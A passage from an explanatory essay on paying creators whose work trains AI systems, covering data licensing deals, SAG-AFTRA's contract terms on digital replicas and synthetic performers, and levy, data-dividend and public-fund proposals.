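| News Corp, owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, to OpenAI | May 2024; reportedly over $250 million across five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | New and archived articles, to improve its products and to show in ChatGPT's answers | News Corp | News Corp |
| The book publisher HarperCollins to a technology company, reportedly Microsoft | November 2024; $5,000 a book | A three-year licence to train on selected older non-fiction | Each author could accept or refuse | Author and publisher, half each |
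| Shutterstock, a stock-image library, to OpenAI | 2021, extended in 2023 for six years; price undisclosed | Pictures, videos, music and their descriptions | Shutterstock; contributors could later opt out | Shutterstock, which passes part of it on through a fund |
| Universal Music to Udio, which makes a music generator | October 2025; price undisclosed | An end to Universal's lawsuit, and licences for a new service | Universal; artists could choose whether to join the new service | Universal, with a promised share for artists who join |
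| Reddit to Google | February 2024; reportedly about $60 million a year | Continuous access to users' posts | Reddit | Reddit |

News Corp's journalists wrote the articles as part of their jobs, and the company did not announce any share of the licensing income for them. The French newspaper *Le Monde*, which has also licensed its articles to OpenAI, agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its income from such deals.

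HarperCollins asked its authors before licensing their books for AI training, and some refused, including the comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith, who posted his offer online. Earlier that year, the academic publisher Taylor & Francis had sold Microsoft access to its books and journals for an initial $10 million without first asking its authors. Many of them learned about the deal from the news and complained that they had no chance to opt out.

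Shutterstock set up its contributor fund in 2022, more than a year after first licensing data to OpenAI. The fund pays contributors in proportion to how much of their work was in the datasets Shutterstock sold (Chaimanowong, 2026, *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*). This avoids having to trace anybody's influence on a model, but it makes the payments small. To use invented figures, if a fund paid $10 million for 500 million pictures, a contributor with 500 pictures would get $10. Paying by volume also rewards contributors for padding their collections with AI-generated pictures, which Chaimanowong warns would spoil the data for the next model.

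Universal's deal seems better for artists with recording contracts, since they can refuse to join the new service and can expect a share if they agree. A session guitarist who played on the same songs for a flat fee has no royalty contract through which he could receive any money.

Reddit neither asked nor paid the users who wrote the posts it sold. When it listed on the stock market a month later, it let some of its most active users buy shares at the offering price, but they had to invest their own money.

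### Izyumenko on where the money goes

Elena Izyumenko, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues in an October 2026 paper that we can't assume payments for AI training help the people who made the works (described in Rijo 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). Politicians often defend such payments in the name of creators' human rights. In March 2026, for example, the European Parliament called widespread copying by AI companies a clear violation of creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko replies that this defence confuses two rights.

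Authors can sell or license their copyright, which often ends up with a publisher, label or studio. They also have a separate right under an international covenant of 1966, which says everyone may benefit from the protection of the "moral and material interests" resulting from their own scientific, literary or artistic work. The UN committee that monitors the covenant has said that companies can't hold this right. So stricter copyright rules could bring companies more money without helping any author, and a government that appeals to human rights has to ask whether authors are actually paid. Izyumenko examines two ways to pay authors directly, a levy on AI companies and a right to payment that creators keep after selling their copyright, and finds a weakness in each.

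The deals largely support her argument. News Corp and Reddit kept the money, and Taylor & Francis sold its authors' work without consulting them. Her argument is less persuasive for the HarperCollins deal and the Anthropic settlement, where half the money goes to authors.

A publisher could say that it bought the rights and took the risk that a book would fail, so the income is its own. Authors may gain indirectly if a richer publisher pays better advances, but nothing obliges it to. An advance paid before language models existed can't have included a price for training them, just as the fees that Ana's clients paid in 2010 couldn't. Like the elderly mother in Hart's example, authors who rely on their publisher's generosity can benefit but can't insist on it, even though they wrote the books.

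Izyumenko addresses who should receive the money if creators have a claim, but doesn't establish that training on their work gives them one. The UN committee links the right in the covenant to authors' ability to earn an adequate living, and Ben is an author too. If image generators have made it impossible to make a living by drawing, his complaint under the covenant seems as strong as Ana's.

### What the buyers were paying for

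A licensing deal might show that the buyer accepts that it owes something to the people whose work it uses. But the buyer might just be paying to avoid a lawsuit or to get a convenient supply of good material.

The Anthropic settlement is best explained by the company's wish to limit its legal risk. The sum depended on what a court might have awarded for piracy, and a book's eligibility depended on its copyright registration. Neither depended on how useful the book was. Anthropic still maintains that training on books is fair use. Udio likewise got its licence while Universal was suing it.

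The HarperCollins price also looks like a payment to avoid legal risk. The buyer paid $5,000 a book before any American court had decided whether training a generative model was fair use. Under Alsup's later ruling, it could have bought one copy of each book for perhaps $20 and scanned it. Some of the difference may have paid for clean digital files, but it is hard to believe that these were worth thousands of dollars a book.

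Access seems to matter more in Reddit's case. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so it couldn't have sued Google for copying them, although it could have tried to block Google's crawlers or sue over Reddit's terms of use. It could sell Google a fast, reliable supply of new conversations. News Corp's deal with OpenAI probably combined access with legal protection. OpenAI got current news and avoided a possible lawsuit from a large publisher, like the one the *New York Times* had filed five months earlier.

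Companies' descriptions of their deals don't help much in separating these motives, because the wording can affect their lawsuits. If developers regularly pay for training data, a judge is more likely to find that unlicensed training takes away a sale, which counts against fair use. The trial judge in the Ross case accepted that there was a market for training data, but Alsup thought authors had no right to it. Publishers therefore have a reason to call a deal a training licence, and developers to say they are paying for access or for the right to display articles.

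There is some evidence that companies recognise a moral claim. HarperCollins let its authors refuse, and Shutterstock paid contributors for data it had already sold. Adobe is perhaps the clearest case, because it both developed the AI system and ran the stock library that supplied the pictures. It trained its image generator, Firefly, on those pictures under terms that it said already allowed this, then began paying the contributors a bonus in 2023. Some objected because Adobe hadn't asked them first.

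Self-interest could explain even these cases. Shutterstock and Adobe need people to keep uploading pictures. HarperCollins may have doubted that its old contracts covered AI training, and the Authors Guild insists they don't. But we can't tell from a company's motive whether it owed the money, since someone who repays a loan only because the lender threatened to sue still owed it.

Who goes unpaid is better evidence of why companies pay. Developers have mostly paid people who can sue or who have new work to sell. A company that thought it owed something for using people's work would also have to worry about everyone else whose work it used. Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild told NPR that a licence can also control how a chatbot uses a book in its answers, but only someone with enough bargaining power can insist on such a term.

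If Judge Stein rules that training is fair use, and higher courts agree, developers should pay less to avoid legal risk. Reddit would still have new posts to sell. A publisher with a list of old books would have much less to sell, since a developer could buy a copy of each. An illustrator's old portfolio would be worth almost nothing to developers, because they already have it.

### Contributors whom no deal reaches

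Ana has no publisher or stock library to negotiate for her, and the sites that show her drawings belong to her clients. A forum user whose site has sold his posts is no better off, because he has no part in the deal. Chaimanowong notes that a series of negotiated deals tends to leave out independent creators like these.

Developers also summarize their training data so vaguely that most contributors can't tell whether their work was used. Authors in the Anthropic case could check a list of titles only because a lawsuit had forced the company to disclose what it downloaded. Nobody has published such a list of the pictures used to train an image generator like the one Ana lost her clients to.

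Collective licences could pay more people. In Britain, the societies that collect copying fees for writers and publishers are developing one for AI training. A developer would buy a single licence and the societies would share out the fee, so writers would no longer each need a contract with a developer. But the scheme depends on developers wanting a licence, and it covers only published writing, so neither Ana nor the forum user would get anything from it.

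## What have performers' unions won on digital replicas and synthetic performers?

Screen actors, unlike Ana, have a union that negotiates for nearly everyone in their trade. If an illustrator turns down $50 for her drawings, another illustrator can accept it. But the big American studios have agreed to minimum terms for the actors they hire, so no actor can undercut the others by accepting less.

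SAG-AFTRA represents American actors, broadcasters and other performers. Its contracts distinguish digital replicas, which reproduce the voice or likeness of a particular person, from synthetic performers, which look human but don't resemble anyone in particular. It is easy to see whom a studio should pay for a replica, but much harder for a synthetic performer, because the system that generates it may have learned from thousands of actors.

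### The 2023 contract

SAG-AFTRA's members went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI. The union's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) summarises the film and television contract that followed. Before scanning an actor to make a digital replica, a studio had to give her 48 hours' notice and get her consent in a clause or document that she signed separately. Before using the replica, it usually had to give her a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica would do.

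The studio then had to pay her for the days she would have worked playing the scenes herself. If an actor earns $2,000 a day and her replica plays scenes that would have taken her three days, the studio owes her $6,000, plus any residuals, the payments actors get when a film or programme is shown again or sold to new markets. It owes her nothing extra if her salary already covered those days. To use the replica in another film, the studio normally had to ask again and pay at least the union's minimum for a day's acting. Replicas could still save a studio money on sets and travel, but not much on wages.

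The right to consent protects an actor less if she needs the job. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* acknowledges that studios can make scanning a condition of hiring. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said in KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language* that an actor could refuse a replica after being hired and still collect her pay. An unknown actor at an audition has no such protection. She is better off than the employees Meta recorded, since she knows what the studio wants and what it will pay, but she can refuse only by giving up the work.

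In its answers, the union also points out that the studio legally owns the footage, so the consent rules are exceptions the union won by bargaining. Actors got their fees without settling who owns what a model learns. Their claim rests on a promise, the simplest source of special rights that Hart describes.

The terms for synthetic performers were much looser. A studio that wanted to use one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". It needed an actor's consent only if it put her name and a facial feature, such as her nose, into a prompt and that feature was recognisable in the result.

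Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI during the talks, attacked the deal for accepting synthetic performers at all. Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) noted that nobody builds them from scans of specific people, but that the models behind them learn from real actors. The union told members that a synthetic performer was "not based on an actual performer", which is true only in that it isn't based on any single performer. Everyone whose films had trained the model contributed to the synthetic performer, and the contract gave none of them a fee.

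On training itself, the studios agreed only to meet the union regularly and discuss "remuneration, if any". The union replied to its critics that no Hollywood union had won an express right to consent to training, and that courts were still deciding whether the law required consent. It also argued that, if not for the clause on synthetic performers, studios could have used them without telling anybody.

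### Better terms for replicas in 2026

The next contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Members ratified it on 4 June with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). But only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so fewer than 18% of those eligible voted for it. About 30% did in 2023, based on the result in *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve 2023 TV/Theatrical Contracts Tentative Agreement* (NYC Central Labor Council, 2023). The low turnout may be weak evidence of what members thought of the AI terms, since no strike was in prospect this time and most people expected the contract to pass.

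The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out several improvements the contract makes to the rules on replicas. Under the 2023 contract, the studio and the actor could agree on any price for a replica that came from outside the production, such as one an actor had made herself and licensed. The studio must now pay at least the union's minimum for a day's acting, roughly $1,280, and residuals if a live actor would have earned them.

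From July 2027, new productions will also need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub her performance into another language. Studios can't use an actor's replica during a strike if they would need her consent and she could refuse to work. Studios must have a business reason for asking to scan someone, but they don't have to volunteer it.

The most interesting change for contributors is that the new contract gives actors whose replicas are made from footage already shot for the film the same rights as actors who were scanned. Like Ana, such an actor did no extra work to supply the data. But the studio needs recordings of her to make her replica, and audiences will recognise the result. Among the illustrators, only Hollie Mengert is in a similar position.

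### The Tilly Tax

In September 2025 a London production company promoted Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated young woman, as an actress whom talent agents might soon sign. SAG-AFTRA made the same complaint as Ana, that the program behind Norwood was trained on the work of countless professional performers without permission or pay.

The union entered the 2026 negotiations seeking a "Tilly Tax", under which a studio using a synthetic performer would pay a fund what a union member would have earned in the role. Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*, quoted Crabtree-Ireland's reason for it: "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans." The tax did not depend on how the AI system was trained. A studio would have owed it even if every actor in the training data had consented and been paid well, but would have owed nothing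 for using a system trained on pirated films to generate a dragon.

The tax would have removed the largest saving from using a synthetic performer in many roles. The synthetic performer would still have cost slightly less than a human one, because it needs no trailer, insurance or lunch break.

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who called the proposal a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have long resisted rules for technology that nobody uses yet. This isn't a very good reason, because people usually find it easier to agree on a price before anyone's budget depends on it, and a studio with no plans to use synthetic performers would have paid nothing. But if some studios did plan to use them, refusing made sense.

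In their agreement with the union, the studios declare that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A studio that wants to use one must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule.

The studio must also show that the synthetic performer adds value over a digital replica, not just over a live actor. According to Crabtree-Ireland, producers usually justify synthetic performers by pointing to stunts that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a human. A replica can do those too, and he sees very little difference between the two in what they can do. With a replica, a real actor has consented and gets paid. That leaves the studio with fewer excuses for using a synthetic performer, though it could reasonably want one for a character who is an AI.

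If a studio breaks the rules, the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides accept. The union can ask for more than the human actor would have earned. This matters because studios, like AI developers, have little incentive to ask permission if they can pay the normal fee later. Suppose the role would have paid $30,000 and the studio has an even chance of losing the arbitration. If damages stopped at $30,000, the studio would expect to pay $15,000 for breaking the rule, half the cost of hiring the actor. The possibility of higher damages could make breaking the rule more expensive than following it, although nobody knows yet how much an arbitrator would award.

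### What advertisers agreed to

Advertisers had already accepted something close to a Tilly Tax. In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA signed a three-year commercials contract with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies (SAG-AFTRA 2025). The contract forbids producers to use a synthetic performer mainly to save money on human ones. A producer who does so anyway owes the union's health and pension plans what a human would have earned in the role.

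Even a producer with a better reason has to pay the plans something if a human actor appears in the same advertisement. The producer starts with one and a half times the session fee (the basic fee for filming), then adds a percentage of the sum of that amount and the usual fees for showing the advertisement. The wording is a little ambiguous, but it seems to make a synthetic performer much cheaper than an actor.

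For example, suppose a session fee is $800, the fees for showing the advertisement are $8,000, and producers contribute 20% of pay to the plans. A human actor costs $8,800 plus a $1,760 contribution, or $10,560. A synthetic performer costs $1,200 plus a contribution of 20% of $9,200 (the $1,200 plus the $8,000), or $3,040. So the ban on using synthetic performers to save money matters more than the fee, and to enforce it the union would have to prove the producer's motive.

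If an advertisement has no human actors, the contract sets no price, and the producer and the union negotiate the contribution, "if any". This is an odd gap, because such an advertisement replaces the most people.

The contract's rules on replicas are more exact, and it illustrates them with an example. An actor films an advertisement for a light yogurt and consents to a replica that will float, to represent the product's lightness. Her consent also allows the advertiser to later show the replica riding a magic carpet, but the advertiser must ask again before showing it meditating on a mountain. She gets one and a half session fees for each new advertisement, and one full session fee can count towards the normal fees for showing it. When the advertiser's right to keep the replica ends, it must delete every copy and confirm this to her in writing within 90 days.

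One clause comes closest to paying a contributor to a synthetic performer. If a producer creates one by giving the system a particular actor's name, photograph or recording, it needs her consent and must pay her at least the minimum session fee. By definition, the result isn't recognisable as her. She is paid because the producer used her to create it, which is what Ana wants. But the clause covers only actors the producer identified in the prompt, not the thousands from whom the system learned what a face looks like.

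### If Ana and Ben were actors

Suppose that Ana and Ben are actors in SAG-AFTRA, and that a developer trained a video system on Ana's films but not on Ben's. The table shows what each could expect under these contracts.

| What a producer does | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a replica of Ana in a film she isn't working on | At least a day's pay, if she consents | Nothing |
| Prompts the system with Ana's name to create a synthetic performer for an advertisement | At least one session fee, if she consents | Nothing |
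| Uses the system to create a synthetic performer beside a human actor in an advertisement | No fee, but the producer pays into her health and pension plans | The same as Ana |
| Uses the system to create a synthetic performer for a film role | No fixed fee, but the union can object | The same as Ana |

The replica rules create a special claim, because they pay the person the studio copied. The rules on synthetic performers protect human jobs, so they protect Ben as much as Ana, and they would still apply if the developer had trained the system on neither actor's films.

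This is a sensible way to protect jobs. When a studio gives a part to a synthetic performer, nobody can say which actor would have got it, so there is no individual to compensate.

But payments to the plans don't necessarily help the people who lost work. Actors have to earn a minimum amount to qualify for the health plan, and the 2026 film contract raises that minimum by 1% a year, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. If Ben lost most of his roles, he could lose his health coverage just as producers started paying more into the plan. An actor like Dev, who had lost nothing and contributed nothing to the training, would keep his coverage. A French actor whose films had been used to train the system would get nothing from the plans unless she also worked under the union's contracts.

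### When a studio sells performances for training

The 2026 film and television contract deals with training in a single clause. It applies when all of the following are true:

- A studio licenses performances made under the union's film or television contracts.
- The buyer is a company that isn't affiliated with the studio.
- The studio gets something in return.
- The buyer will use the performances to train a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public.

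The studio must then give the union written notice. If the union asks and signs suitable confidentiality agreements, the studio must also meet with it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

The contract's clause on AI training is a good deal weaker than a duty to bargain, though some news reports have called it one. Under American labour law, an employer with a duty to bargain must negotiate in good faith and generally can't impose its own terms until the talks reach a deadlock. Under the training clause, a studio could apparently sign the licence first, tell the union, listen to its objections and pay the actors nothing. The same contract requires studios to bargain over synthetic performers, so the two sides knew how to write such a duty.

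The conditions leave out some likely cases. The clause doesn't cover transfers between affiliated companies, and Amazon both owns a film studio and develops AI models. In 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on its film library for Lionsgate's own use. A similar deal today would probably fall outside the clause, since the public couldn't use the system. And if a developer copies films without a licence, the studio has nothing to report.

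The clause gives actors, through their union, some information that most contributors don't have. The union should at least hear about some of the licences that studios grant. It may have to keep the details from its members, but it will know about those licences when the contract comes up for renewal.

The commercials contract goes much further, barring producers from using performances in advertisements to train generative AI, or letting anyone else do so, without the union's consent. This covers both old and new performances. SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025) describes these terms as the first restrictions on training AI models with performers' work. The right belongs to the union, so individual actors can't refuse or agree to training on their own. The contract also leaves a gap, because a producer who transfers an advertisement to another company is no longer responsible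 for how the new owner uses it.

Advertisers probably gave up this right more easily because old advertisements aren't worth much to an AI developer, while a studio's film library might be worth a lot.

### Writers, voice actors and Equity

The Writers Guild of America ratified its own four-year contract in April 2026. Studios must hold regular meetings with the guild about AI and notify it if they license writers' work for AI training, but they don't have to pay the writers. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) calls the writers' safeguards notably weaker than the actors', and suggests that the guild gave up stronger AI terms for $321 million towards its health plan. That comparison is fair for AI systems that do a union member's work, but on training, both unions won little more than notice and discussion.

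SAG-AFTRA's members also work in animation, where audiences never see the actor and a synthetic voice might be easier to use unnoticed. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reported on 29 October that members had approved contracts that have stronger AI protections and also run until June 2030.

The 2025 video game contract followed a strike, mainly over AI, that began in July 2024 and lasted about a year. The union complained that companies were treating some of the people who perform characters' movements as sources of data rather than as performers. Developers have treated people like Ana similarly. The new contract requires companies to get consent for digital replicas and disclose how they use them, and it lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. In January, Smizer and Thomas (2026) announced in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media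 Agreement* that the full text was available.

In Britain, the actors' union Equity held a ballot in December 2025, while it was negotiating with producers over AI. About three-quarters of the film and television members it polled took part, and more than 99% of those who voted said they would refuse digital scanning on set to win better protection. The ballot didn't commit anyone to refuse. Refusing may also be a weak threat, because a studio that can build a replica from ordinary footage doesn't need a scan.

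Equity has another tactic that could help contributors more directly. British data protection law lets people ask a company what personal information it holds about them, and in October 2025 the union threatened to organise mass requests. One of its members, the Scottish actor Briony Monroe, believed her image had been used to create Tilly Norwood, which the company behind Norwood denied. These requests don't get anyone paid, but they don't depend on copyright either, so an actor can make one even if a studio owns all her films. Illustrators have less to gain, because a drawing usually contains no personal information about the person who drew it.

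### Are the terms too weak?

Critics inside SAG-AFTRA say that "significant additional value" is too vague and that studios will test its limits. According to TheWrap's sources, the two sides never agreed on a definition. A studio could argue that a synthetic performer adds value because the director can change her performance at any time without calling anyone back to the set, or even that the money the studio saves will pay for better effects. The second argument is weaker because the test refers to value to the film, but an arbitrator could still accept it.

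The critics also dislike the length of the contract. Hollywood contracts normally last three years, but the studios wanted a fourth to avoid another strike. Until 2030 the union can bargain and go to arbitration over synthetic performers, but as RedShark News points out, it can't strike over AI. If the technology keeps improving and an early ruling goes against the actors, they would have a long wait before they could strike over it.

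Crabtree-Ireland replies that vagueness worries studios too, and that this uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which producers would have to allow for when scheduling the cast, crew and studio space. He thinks this delay will discourage the use of synthetic performers in films, much as the payments do in advertisements. The union argues that the test and the threat of arbitration will together limit synthetic performers to rare cases.

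He is probably right about expensive films, where a month's delay costs more than the actor would have. The deterrent is weaker for a studio with hundreds of cheap background roles to fill, particularly if it can start the process months in advance. An uncertain rule also favours whichever side wins the first few cases, a gamble that a fixed payment would have avoided. But a studio can budget for a fixed payment more easily than for an arbitration it might lose.

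The union's strongest reply is that it could hardly have won more. It said in 2023 that labour law limits what it can demand in bargaining, and that a ban might backfire because the union has no control over companies that haven't signed its contracts. A company that has never signed with the union can still make short dramas for phones with no human actors and owe nothing to anyone under these terms.

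Crabtree-Ireland has asked Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give people ownership of their own voice and likeness. It would protect both union members and non-members from unauthorised replicas, but it wouldn't help an actor who loses a part to a synthetic performer that isn't a replica of a real person.

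## Should payment go to individual contributors, to creators as a group, or to everyone?

Most people whose work trained AI systems have no union to bargain for them. To get money to them, a government would have to charge every developer and then decide whom to pay. It could pay each contributor for what their data added to the system, pay creators as a group, or pay the whole population.

### Data as labor

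The idea of paying individuals for their data is older than today's image generators. In 2018 the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl argued that technology companies should pay people for their data, and that "data unions" could help people bargain for payment. The same year Weyl and several colleagues urged companies to treat data as labor rather than as a byproduct of users' activity. In 2019 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for a data dividend that would give Californians a share of what companies earned from their data.

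Companies that hire experts to write examples pay only for new work, whereas a dividend could also pay people for drawings they posted in 2010 or film ratings they left over many years. But a dividend needs a rule for dividing the money. Most early supporters wanted to pay people according to how much their data improved the system, and Vincent and colleagues simulated the effects of doing so.

They used ten datasets that researchers often use to train simple programs, for example to tell whether a customer review is favourable or whether a patient has heart disease. The smallest had 242 training examples and the largest about 420,000. They used influence functions to estimate each example's effect on the program. Turning these estimates into payments takes some judgment because some examples make a program worse, and few people would want to charge the contributors of those examples. The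 table shows how the rules they tried would divide $100 among four people with invented scores.

| Effect on the program | Raise every score by the same amount, until the lowest is zero | Count harmful effects as zero | Ignore whether the effect is good or bad | Pay the top half double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps by 4 | $38 | $80 | $20 | $33.30 |
| Helps by 1 | $32 | $20 | $5 | $33.30 |
| No effect | $30 | $0 | $0 | $16.70 |
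| Harms by 15 | $0 | $0 | $75 | $16.70 |

A developer can learn from a harmful example, perhaps by discovering that someone labelled it wrongly, so paying the most harmful contributor the most may be less perverse than it looks.

Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. The index for American incomes was 39.1 in 2016. When they raised every score by the same amount, most people in eight of the datasets got about the same dividend. When they counted harmful effects as zero, or ignored whether effects were good or bad, the index for some dividends was around 80. In a dataset about adults' incomes, a small group got 25 to 50 times the average, and under one of the rules the median man got 2.5 times as much as the median woman.

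The other two datasets held reviews from Yelp and Amazon. Some people had written many more reviews than others, so dividends were very unequal even when every review earned the same amount. The inequality almost disappeared when the researchers added up each person's scores and then raised all the totals by the same amount.

The rules that gave the most equal results depended little on measured value. In the table, raising every score by 15 puts someone who made no difference within $8 of the best contributor. That is nearly a flat payment, which a government could make without access to a company's models. California might not have had that access. The measurements were also poor for the kind of program that matters most here. Estimates for the simplest programs agreed closely with the results of retraining (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation was only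 0.24 for a neural network that sorted pictures of clothes, and image generators are far larger neural networks.

### A levy on developers

Most recent proposals collect the money in a fund instead. Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, would charge AI companies a levy and share it among copyright owners whose work the companies used without a licence. The largest companies would pay first. University researchers, very small firms and companies that had licensed all their material would pay little or nothing.

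A levy on AI companies would have a precedent in a 1992 American law, which charges makers and importers of digital audio recorders 2% of the wholesale price, up to $8 a device, because buyers were likely to use the recorders to copy music. Artists and publishers share the money. AI companies don't sell a comparable device, so Pasquale and Sun suggest charging for each dataset or training run, for answers or subscriptions, or as a percentage of spending or revenue. Developers spend heavily on engineers and computers, so a government could set the levy high enough to make them spend as much on data. Or it could charge 5% of revenue, which would be $500 million a year for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion.

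Critics say the money would be trivial if split among so many people. Pasquale and Sun reply that Books3 contained nearly 200,000 books, so a levy of $50 million would bring about $250 a book. But that assumes only authors with books in Books3 get paid. If the same $50 million were divided evenly among a billion pictures, an illustrator with 500 of them would get $25.

They also think a levy would be worthwhile even if nobody could find a fair way to share it out, since it would take a wrongful gain away from developers and reduce their power. That might be a good reason to tax developers, but it doesn't give Ana a better claim to the money than Ben has.

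Copyright owners who dislike the levy could opt out and seek a better deal, but only after documenting that a system's output had infringed their copyright. Ana probably couldn't do that, because she can lose clients to the system even if it never copies any particular drawing.

### A right to license learning

The "learnright" that Pasquale and colleagues proposed a year later would make payment depend on individual licences. RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* explains that creators would have to register their works, somewhat as inventors do, and that developers would need permission to train on anything in the register. The right would not apply to people learning from a work.

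Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era* defends treating machines differently from human learners, because copyright left learning unrestricted at a time when nobody could take in thousands of artists' work at once and produce endless variations on it. This is a sensible reason for a legislature to create a new right, and the legislature wouldn't need to show that developers stole anything under the old rules.

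Still, a learnright would do little for Ana. A developer can do without any one illustrator, so it can ignore those who ask for more than a few dollars, whether or not they have registered. A learnright would be worth most to a news archive or someone with an unusual style. Pasquale and Sun's levy would pay small amounts to people whom a developer could easily replace.

### European proposals

In a resolution of 10 March 2026, which isn't law, the European Parliament called for payment to creators and a way to opt out of training. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that in January members were pushing for a presumption against uncompensated training, which developers could rebut only by disclosing what they had used. That would help Ana, who can't easily prove that a developer used her drawings. Bansal (2026) reports in *AI is learning from creators’ work* that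 an Australian parliamentary committee has also backed payment.

The French AI developer Mistral has called for a European content levy, and the think tank Open Future has since developed a more detailed version. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that any company selling access in the European Union to a model trained on publicly available content pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single fund. The levy would apply regardless of where the company trained the model. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, but selling access to open-source models would not be.

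Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through the societies that already collect their royalties, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Authors couldn't sign away their right to this share in a contract with a publisher. This answers much of Izyumenko's worry about who gets the money. Libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects would also get a fixed share. Open Future hasn't settled the percentage or the size of the shares.

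In return, owners would lose their current right to opt public work out of training. Anyone who wanted to refuse would have to put her work behind a paywall or some other barrier, which Chloe can't easily do if clients find her through her website. Developers could train on everything else without negotiating, which may be why a developer would ask for a levy on itself.

The proposal could also leave less good material on the public web. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, argue that creators used to share work openly in exchange for credit and visitors, and that this bargain has broken down. They cite research showing that the more valuable content is, the more likely its owners are to withhold it. If private licences pay better than the fund, owners of the best material will have another reason to restrict access to it.

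### Language and culture as a shared inheritance

Writers and illustrators whose work trains AI systems rely on things they didn't invent, such as English and perspective. *Unjust Deserts* (2008), by Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly, argues more generally that most of what a modern economy produces comes from knowledge that earlier generations built up. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow estimated that technical progress accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949. Alperovitz and Daly think living inventors and investors add a little to this inheritance, but the market often rewards them as if they had produced nearly all of it. They conclude that the public should get a much larger share.

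Applied to AI, this would give a claim to someone who has never posted anything online. Her claim would rest on having spoken the language, taught it to her children and paid taxes for the schools where writers learned to write.

However, Solow's figures come from the age of tractors and electric motors. If inherited knowledge gives the public a claim on AI profits, it also gives them a claim on Henry Ford's profits and those of a drug company that uses a century of published chemistry. One could reply that AI developers use the inheritance more directly because they copy the text itself, but that seems to be a difference of degree, since the drug company's chemists also read the journals directly. This is a better argument for taxing large fortunes in general than for a special charge on AI.

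Several American politicians and executives now want the public to share in AI profits, though their reasons vary. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill requiring large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of stock to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund that technology firms would pay into, for workers, infrastructure and environmental costs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long suggested an American Equity Fund to distribute gains from owning AI companies, and OpenAI revived the idea in a recent policy paper. Faivre and Cen defend AI taxes as a way to discourage harm, share costs and gains, and pay for regulators, none of which requires showing that the recipients contributed anything.

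### Is a claim that everyone holds still special?

Suppose a government collects $500 million a year, the sum in Pasquale and Sun's example. The table shows what the four illustrators would get under different rules, assuming a billion pictures in the training set, a million professional creators, 250,000 creators who have lost work to AI, and 340 million residents. Ana and Chloe each supplied 500 pictures.

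| Who shares the money | Ana (used, lost work) | Ben (not used, lost work) | Chloe (used, lost nothing) | Dev (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors, per picture | $250 | $0 | $250 | $0 |
| All professional creators, equally | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Creators who lost work, equally | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| All residents, equally | $1.47 | $1.47 | $1.47 | $1.47 |

Only the payment per picture recognises a special claim for contributors. Paying creators who lost work does the most for people in trouble, but it doesn't depend on whether their work was used in training. A levy that pays all professional creators falls between the two. It could be a rough way to pay contributors when nobody knows whose work a developer used, because most professionals probably are contributors. But the more carefully a society tries to pay only those whose work was used, the more it runs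 into the measurement problems that Vincent and colleagues found.

A claim that everyone holds can still come from a contribution. If a whole village belongs to a cooperative, each villager, rich or poor, has the same claim on its profits as a member. Similarly, if everybody helped to make the culture that AI systems learn from, each person could ask developers for a share. Unlike a claim to unemployment benefit, this claim wouldn't depend on being out of work, and the share could rise with the developers' profits. But people in equal need would all have this claim, so it isn't special in the sense that matters between Ana and Ben.

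Public funds would follow contribution even less closely. Alaska pays all eligible residents, including small children who did nothing to produce the oil, a yearly dividend from the state's oil money. An American AI fund would presumably pay a baby in Ohio but not Greg Rutkowski, the Polish artist whose name many people typed into Stable Diffusion. The baby's claim would be a general one, based on being American. That may be a good reason to pay the baby, but it wouldn't affect any claim Rutkowski has.

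### When payment increases displacement

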